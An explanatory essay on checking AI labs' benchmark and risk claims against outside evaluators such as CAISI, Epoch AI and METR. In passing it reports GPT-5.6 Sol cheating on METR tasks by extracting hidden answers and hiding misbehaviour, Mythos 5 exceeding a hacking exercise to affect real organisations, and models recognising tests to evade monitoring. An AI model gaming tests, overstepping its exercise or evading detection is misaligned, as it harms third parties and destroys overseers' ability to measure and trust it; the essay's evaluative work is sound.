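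The two figures cover different numbers of tasks, as the OpenThoughts-Agent team points out. For both to be right, the model would have to solve about 67% of the other 400 tasks. That is very unlikely if the 100 tasks were a random sample, though they could be harder than the rest. OpenSWE comes from a research group, so this case is weak evidence of how the largest labs behave. But it shows that an 18-point gap can remain after the tester matches every setting the developer could name.

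Some of the differences come from details of the test setup that few people would think to report. Anthropic investigated how the computer that runs an agent affects scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. If the tester enforces a strict memory limit, a momentary spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The benchmark's public leaderboard uses a more lenient system, so the same model with the same harness could score higher there.

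The tasks can also change. Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. The OpenThoughts-Agent team found that the corrections changed one mid-sized model's score by 3.0 points, and it cites an audit that found changes of up to 12.0 points for leading agents. A lab's score on version 2.0 and an outsider's on 2.1 could therefore differ by 10 points or more even if both are correct.

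CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, harness and token limit. It applies the same limits to every model, so its scores are good for comparing models. But a lab's score can be well above CAISI's without being inflated.

Outside checks are also scarcer for agent benchmarks. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This may be starting to change. LLM Stats' *How we measure AI* (2026) states that the site now runs more than 200 benchmarks itself and labels developers' scores separately. If it publishes both kinds of score for the same models, a repeat of SPAR's study could use a much larger sample.

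### Accurate scores, disputed conclusions

CAISI's tests of two Chinese open-weight models show how a lab's scores can all be accurate while its summary of them is too generous.

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek said the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. They disagreed mainly because they had used different benchmarks. V4 scored 90% on science questions, against 91% for Opus 4.6, and did better than Opus on a mathematics test. It was well behind Opus on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

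| Test that DeepSeek did not report | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles that are not public | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another language | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | 46% |

CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked tests because V4 did badly on them. But it is an American agency comparing Chinese models with American ones, and nobody outside the agency can check PortBench. The same comparison by a tester in another country would be useful.

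The pattern was similar for GLM-5.2 in July. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on the private PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. It also scored lower than Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-bench Verified, 75% against 87%, so the disagreement over its coding ability doesn't depend only on a private test.

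A study of reporting gaps that used only the scores CAISI reproduced would not detect either case. Such a study tests whether published scores are accurate, but the dispute here is about which scores a lab chose to publish and what it concluded from them.

### Why agreement does not rule out contamination

If a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data, the model's score will be too high no matter who runs the test. The gap between the lab's score and an independent one will then be close to zero.

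Suppose a model can solve 70% of new questions like those in GPQA Diamond, but has memorised the answers to 40 of the benchmark's 198 questions. It will get those 40 right and about 111 of the other 158, for a score of 76%. If the lab and an independent tester both get 76%, the lab has reported its result accurately, but both scores overstate the model's ability by about 6 points.

The same reasoning applies to a lab that trains its model heavily on practice questions closely resembling a benchmark. *How We Built This* lists such training among the things SPAR's method can't detect. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own results, especially on MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, because many models have trained on material that may overlap with it.

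When a model finds answers online during the test, the lab's score can differ from an outsider's, because one tester may have blocked a site that the other left open. If the outsider's score is lower, it may be the more accurate one.

Testers have to change the questions to detect contamination in the training data. One method is to compare a model's results on problems published before and after its training cutoff. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites earlier research in which GPT-4o and several DeepSeek models did much worse on programming problems published on the website LeetCode after the models' cutoff or release dates. The overview also notes that a set of recent problems may be too small to give a precise score. The newer problems could also be harder, so a drop is most convincing as evidence of contamination when other models of similar ability don't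 show it.

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a public science test, but fell behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions it couldn't have seen. This could be because V4 saw the GPQA Diamond questions in training, but the other two tests also measure different skills, and V4 may be weaker at those. A new set of science questions of the same difficulty would be a better test of whether V4 had memorised the old ones.

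## What outside evaluation can establish and how to weigh it against a lab's claim

Epoch AI's tests are among the best checks on labs' own scores. Epoch AI also built a well-known mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for and largely owns. That is no reason to doubt its results on GPQA Diamond, but it does mean that anyone who calls an evaluator "independent" should specify how, since the evaluator may still depend on the lab in other ways.

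### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator's funding is independent if its income doesn't come from the lab. Its access is independent if it can test the model without the lab's permission. Its method is independent if it chooses the tasks, harness and scoring rules itself, and its publication is independent if the lab can't stop it from reporting a bad result.

An evaluator's access to a model can conflict with its independence from the lab. Anyone can pay to test a released model without needing anything else from the lab. Unreleased models, versions without safeguards and a model's unedited reasoning are available only by agreement, and the lab can set conditions. Evaluators with more access may therefore be less free to publish what they find.

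| Evaluator | Funding | Access | Method | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Largely grants, plus commissioned work, some of it for OpenAI | Mostly released models | Its own prompts and limits | Free to publish any model's FrontierMath score, but not OpenAI's questions |
| Artificial Analysis | Sells subscriptions and testing services, including to AI companies | Mostly released models, some before release | Its own standard settings, which it publishes | Publishes its own rankings |
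| METR | Donations | Often deep, by agreement with the lab | Its own tasks and harness, plus information from the lab | The lab can review the text, with rights that vary by project |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | By agreement, sometimes with safeguards off | Its own tests | Publishes its own reports, including on its own mistakes |

Artificial Analysis has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks. It also has a commercial reason to be accurate, since its rankings are worth little if buyers stop trusting them, and rivals can rerun many of its tests.

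The AI Security Institute is government-funded (Moody, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, 2026), so it does not need the labs' money. But it relies on labs for early access, and the British government has signed cooperation agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute's conduct this summer is better evidence than its funding that it is free to publish. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the usual cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on this on 4 August, although the incident reflected badly on its own test as well as on Anthropic's model.

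METR is the hardest of the four to classify. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

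The point about authority is hard to dispute, but a reader who wants to know whether a lab's claim is true needs less from METR than a regulator would. For that reader, METR only has to be competent and candid, and it has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's reasoning.

METR's right to publish depends on the project. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. Anthropic could veto the whole of a review that METR published on 20 October. For a review published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. The November terms are much better for readers. When a lab has a veto, readers wouldn't see a review it had blocked, so even a series of frank published reviews can't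 show that the lab blocked none.

### The benchmark OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI announced its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI couldn't disclose OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December with a record score on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for them.

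Epoch AI was always free to test any company's model and publish the scores. The worry is that OpenAI, unlike its rivals, could have used the solutions in training or tuned its model on the problems. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's o3 score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the 50 held-out problems. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the material. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* wanted the promise in writing, because breaking a written commitment would be a bigger legal risk for the company.

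A held-out set is a sensible check, but one with only 50 problems can reveal only a large effect. If a model scores about 60%, the standard error is about 3 points on 250 problems and 7 points on 50, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The model would have to score about 15 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had for anyone to be fairly confident that the difference wasn't due to chance.

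The problems themselves turned out to be a bigger source of error. When Epoch AI released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty because of a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer in the key or a bug in the program that checks answers. On 12 June 2026 it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the original problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

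The corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's own posts. So the first version was reasonable for ranking models' mathematical ability but poor for measuring how good any of them was. Comparing a lab's score with Epoch AI's would not have exposed the errors, because a wrong answer key marks a correct answer wrong whoever runs the test. A reader now also has to check which version a FrontierMath score comes from, because an outside result on the corrected problems could be higher than a lab's older figure even if the model hasn't changed.

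The audit counts in Epoch AI's favour because Epoch published its finding that its best-known product was six times as faulty as it had estimated.

### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the model on the tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. In its simplest form the curve is

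p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human's time, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. With a horizon of 11 hours and b equal to 1, the model would succeed on about 92% of one-hour tasks and 10% of 100-hour tasks. The hours are a measure of difficulty for people, so an 11-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 11 hours.

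METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In some intermediate submissions, Sol hid code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three different rules for handling these attempts.

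| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work. Each rule has a problem. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a loophole. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

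The test was also close to its limit. In January METR (2026) had expanded its task set from 170 to 228, but only 31 of those tasks are estimated to take people eight hours or more. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours extends the curve well past the length of most of METR's tasks.

METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Readers who saw only that figure would think OpenAI's model was behind, when "over 270 hours" would put it far ahead of everything else. A fair report needs both numbers, the reason they differ, and METR's warning.

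METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This was a reasonable judgement, but it relied partly on the lab's own numbers, so the two aren't separate evidence. METR cautions that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

The difficulty extends beyond Sol. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was becoming harder to measure how much public models can contribute to AI research.

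### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

Outside reviewers can also assess a lab's argument. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is low. METR has reviewed several of these reports, and its verdicts are easy to misquote.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the risk that models with harmful aims of their own would do catastrophic damage. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic left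 out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR describes its review as relatively lightweight, and the review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR "Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", and a company could truthfully quote the second half of that result while leaving out the first.

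In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only Anthropic's report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

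For METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared much more information than before, including a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It is a good sign about the reviewers that more access didn't simply reassure them.

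METR also ran a pilot assessment early in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from what the report notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement places very little burden on a lab, and readers should be warier of an outside review that lacks one.

### The labs' side

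Labs fairly complain that outside testers often don't get a model's best performance. A lab may have spent months learning which tools, instructions and limits suit its model, while an outsider has to test dozens of models with one set-up.

In Epoch AI's set-up for FrontierMath, for example, the model gets a million tokens per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Once it has used 660,000, it has to submit an answer in its next message. It can run Python code, but each run stops after 30 seconds and keeps nothing from earlier runs. These limits are sensible for a test that has to treat every model alike and stay affordable. A lab that allowed more would probably get a higher score from the same model, and that score would also be valid.

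Outside evaluators know that their test setup can affect the results. For a newer benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, Epoch AI also gives models a web search tool and runs each problem four times. At the July launch, it said in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that it still hoped to try techniques from recent AI discoveries in mathematics. METR had a guide from OpenAI on setting up Codex, the company's own coding harness, but it used its own simpler harness to compare Sol's rate of cheating with that of other models. It acknowledges that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats. METR also has limited staff, so it may publish a measurement long after a model's release or skip the model.

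A lab's complaint that outsiders tested its model with the wrong settings can be checked, though it would be less convincing if labs made it about every low score. If the outsider adopts the lab's settings and the gap closes, the lab was right. The gap closed when CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics, but the coding model OpenSWE-32B still scored 18 points lower after outsiders matched every setting its developers could name. A lab that thinks outsiders have underestimated its model can publish its harness and invite them to retest it.

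Labs can blame the test set-up for bad behaviour too, but this argument is weaker, because a badly configured test may explain why a model was able to reach real targets but not why it chose to attack them. Mowshowitz relays a criticism by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who says Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals, and later backed away from this. Dario Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

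How much weak settings matter depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who will use the model with ordinary settings may learn more from the outsider's lower score than from the lab's. Someone judging whether the model is dangerous can treat that score only as a minimum estimate of its abilities, because an attacker may work much harder to get good results than an evaluator with a fixed budget.

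### A procedure for weighing a claim

Checking an important number with the following steps takes perhaps 20 minutes. Most of the benefit comes from the first three, which often show that two scores that seem to conflict measure different things.

1. Write out the exact claim and its date. "GPT-6 Astra gets 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" becomes "On 5 September 2026 OpenAI's launch post gave Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, using OpenAI's own harness and the best result at any effort setting."
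2. Find the earliest source. A news story or database entry usually leads back to a launch post or system card, and several copies of a number count once. Save the page, because OpenAI changed one of Astra's published scores twice in about a day.
3. Match the version and the settings. This means the model's version and safeguards, the benchmark's version, the harness, the effort setting and the number of attempts. Where the lab hasn't disclosed one of these, write "not stated" instead of assuming the usual value.
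4. Look for an outside run, and check the evaluator for each of the four kinds of independence. For a released model and a public test, independence of method matters most. For an unreleased model or a risk assessment, the right to publish matters at least as much.
5. Ask what the lab omitted. Look for benchmarks that it reported for its previous model and dropped for this one, rivals whose scores are missing, and tests that only outsiders ran. DeepSeek's published scores held up when CAISI repeated them, but the model was well behind on three tests DeepSeek hadn't reported.
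6. State a range and what it is based on. If there is a comparable outside score, the range can be narrow. If there isn't, past gaps between labs and outsiders give a rough idea of how far off the lab's number might be.

### A worked example

If a lab announces that its new model scores 80% on a benchmark, and nobody else has tested it, what score would an outside evaluator probably get?

If the benchmark is a well-specified set of questions like GPQA Diamond, the best guide is the seven models whose self-reported scores can be compared with Epoch AI's. The labs' scores were 1.14 points higher on average, and the standard deviation of the gaps was 1.0. A range for one new gap has to allow both for the spread between models and for the uncertainty in an average of only seven:

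1.14 ± 2.45 × 1.0 × √(1 + 1/7) = 1.14 ± 2.6

The usual multiplier for a 95% range based on seven observations is 2.45, so the new gap should be between −1.5 and +3.8 points. Subtracting that gap from 80 gives an outside score of about 76 to 82.

If the reader knows only that the number comes from some AI benchmark, SPAR's 194 pairs are the better guide. Their average gap was 5.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.51 to 6.55. That interval describes the uncertainty in the average, and single gaps vary far more. SPAR's summary doesn't include their spread, but the reader can estimate it from the interval. Half the interval's width is 1.52 points, and dividing that by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.78. If the pairs are independent, multiplying the standard error by √194 gives a standard deviation of about 10.8 points for single gaps.

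If the gaps also roughly follow a normal distribution, 95% of them should be within 1.96 × 10.8, or about 21 points, of the average. A new gap could then range from −16 to +26, and the outside score from 54 to 96. About two-thirds of outside scores would be between 64 and 86.

| What the reader knows about the 80% | Best guess for an outside score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from a well-specified question test | 79 | 76 to 82 |
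| It comes from some benchmark or other | 75 | 54 to 96 |

The second range is too wide to help anyone choose a model, and its exact endpoints are not very reliable. The real gaps are probably lopsided, with a few very large ones. An outside score of 96 would be strange if the lab reported 80, but gaps in that direction do occur. GPT-5's published outside score on MATH-500 is 14 points higher than the lab's own. SPAR also removed the most extreme pairs from its data, so very large gaps may be more common than the calculation implies. The first range is based on only seven older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

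Both ranges predict what another tester would measure, and contamination would raise that score too.

The same figures can be used to estimate how often a reported lead would hold up in an outside test. Suppose a rival lab reports 77% for its own model on the same benchmark. The two average gaps cancel out, but the variation in both remains, so the difference between the gaps has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single gap. On a test like GPQA Diamond, that is about 1.4 points, and a 3-point lead would hold up about 96% of the time. With SPAR's spread, it is about 15 points, and the leader would come out ahead only about 58% of the time. The true figure is probably higher than 58%, because two labs' scores on one benchmark may be too high for the same reason, and that shared error would also cancel out.

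Neither range fits agent tasks well, because changing the harness alone moved one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by almost 30 points. Until someone publishes a large set of matched scores for agents, it is better to give the lab's number with its harness and say that no one has checked it.

### When an outside score should replace the lab's

An outside score should replace the lab's if the evaluator tested the same version of the model on the same questions, with comparable tools and limits, and published enough detail for others to check this. The evaluator has less to gain from a high score, and the lab had more chances to pick a lucky run.

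Even then, the difference has to be larger than chance would likely produce. Suppose the lab reports 80% and the outsider gets 74%, each from one run. On a test with 500 questions, the standard error of the difference from run-to-run luck is at most about 2.7 points, so a 6-point gap is unlikely to be luck and a reader should use 74%. With 200 questions, the standard error could be as high as 4.2 points, so the gap could easily be chance and it would be better to give both scores.

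Readers should also prefer the outside result when it covers the product people can get and the lab's doesn't. Meta's rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick was for a version it hadn't released, so anyone deciding whether to download Maverick should have ignored that number once LMArena ranked the downloadable version. OpenAI's score of 25% for o3 on FrontierMath was a similar case.

In other cases, the two scores measure different things, and a reader should keep both. For example, Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different harnesses. Readers also can't use a score on HLE-Diamond to correct one on the original HLE, or a FrontierMath result from before June 2026 to correct one from after. METR's time horizons don't replace a lab's coding scores, because they measure the length of tasks a model can complete, not the share of a fixed set it solved.

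Outside evaluators are sometimes wrong. Artificial Analysis once marked down Llama 4 Scout for the format of its answers and later raised the score by 7 points. If an outside score published within a day or two of a release is far below the lab's, it is worth checking again after a week. If the lab has objected, it may have named a specific fault that the evaluator can confirm.

### Claims about risk

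A claim that a model is safe has to be weighed by cruder rules than an 80% score, because there are no past gaps from which to estimate a range. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about this that anyone could cleanly verify.

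It helps to report the conclusion and the strength of the evidence separately. "METR agrees that the risk was low but thinks Anthropic's report doesn't establish this" is only one clause longer than "METR agrees that the risk was low", but it leaves a very different impression.

Readers weighing a lab's claim that risk is low need to know why the lab thinks so. If the reason is that the model isn't capable enough, the conclusion may not hold for the next model. If the reason is that safeguards would prevent harm, readers need to know who has tested them. They also need to know the claim's date and which models it covers, which may include some the public has never seen. Labs sometimes revise their risk reports after reviewers have read them. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and the other 3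 March.

When a lab supports a claim with several arguments, it matters whether they depend on the same assumption. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, none stronger than "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. As an illustration with invented numbers, if the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 50% and each argument cuts the odds to a third, four independent arguments reduce the chance to about 1%. But if all four fail whenever a model can tell that it is in a test, they amount to little more than one argument, and the chance falls only to about 25%. This is a real concern, since Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models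 may recognise tests more often than it believes.

A clean result is reassuring only to the extent that the test could have found a problem. OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding misbehaviour, which somewhat reassured METR because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could detect such behaviour. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

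### Facts about leaders

Checking facts about people takes less statistics and more attention to dates. For current directors and trustees, the source to cite is the company's own page, with the date on which it listed them. For an arrival, it is the appointment notice. For a departure, it is the person's own statement or, at a publicly traded company, the filing that reports it. An outside profile adds confirmation only if its compiler learned the fact independently of these sources.

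A company's charter and securities filings are better evidence of who holds power than any page introducing its leaders. A writer should say who can appoint and remove a leader if the documents show it, and otherwise give only the leader's title. For example, a reader can check in the filing whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the legal right to elect a majority of the board, but no document can confirm that the Trust controls Anthropic, because that is a prediction about what would happen in a dispute.
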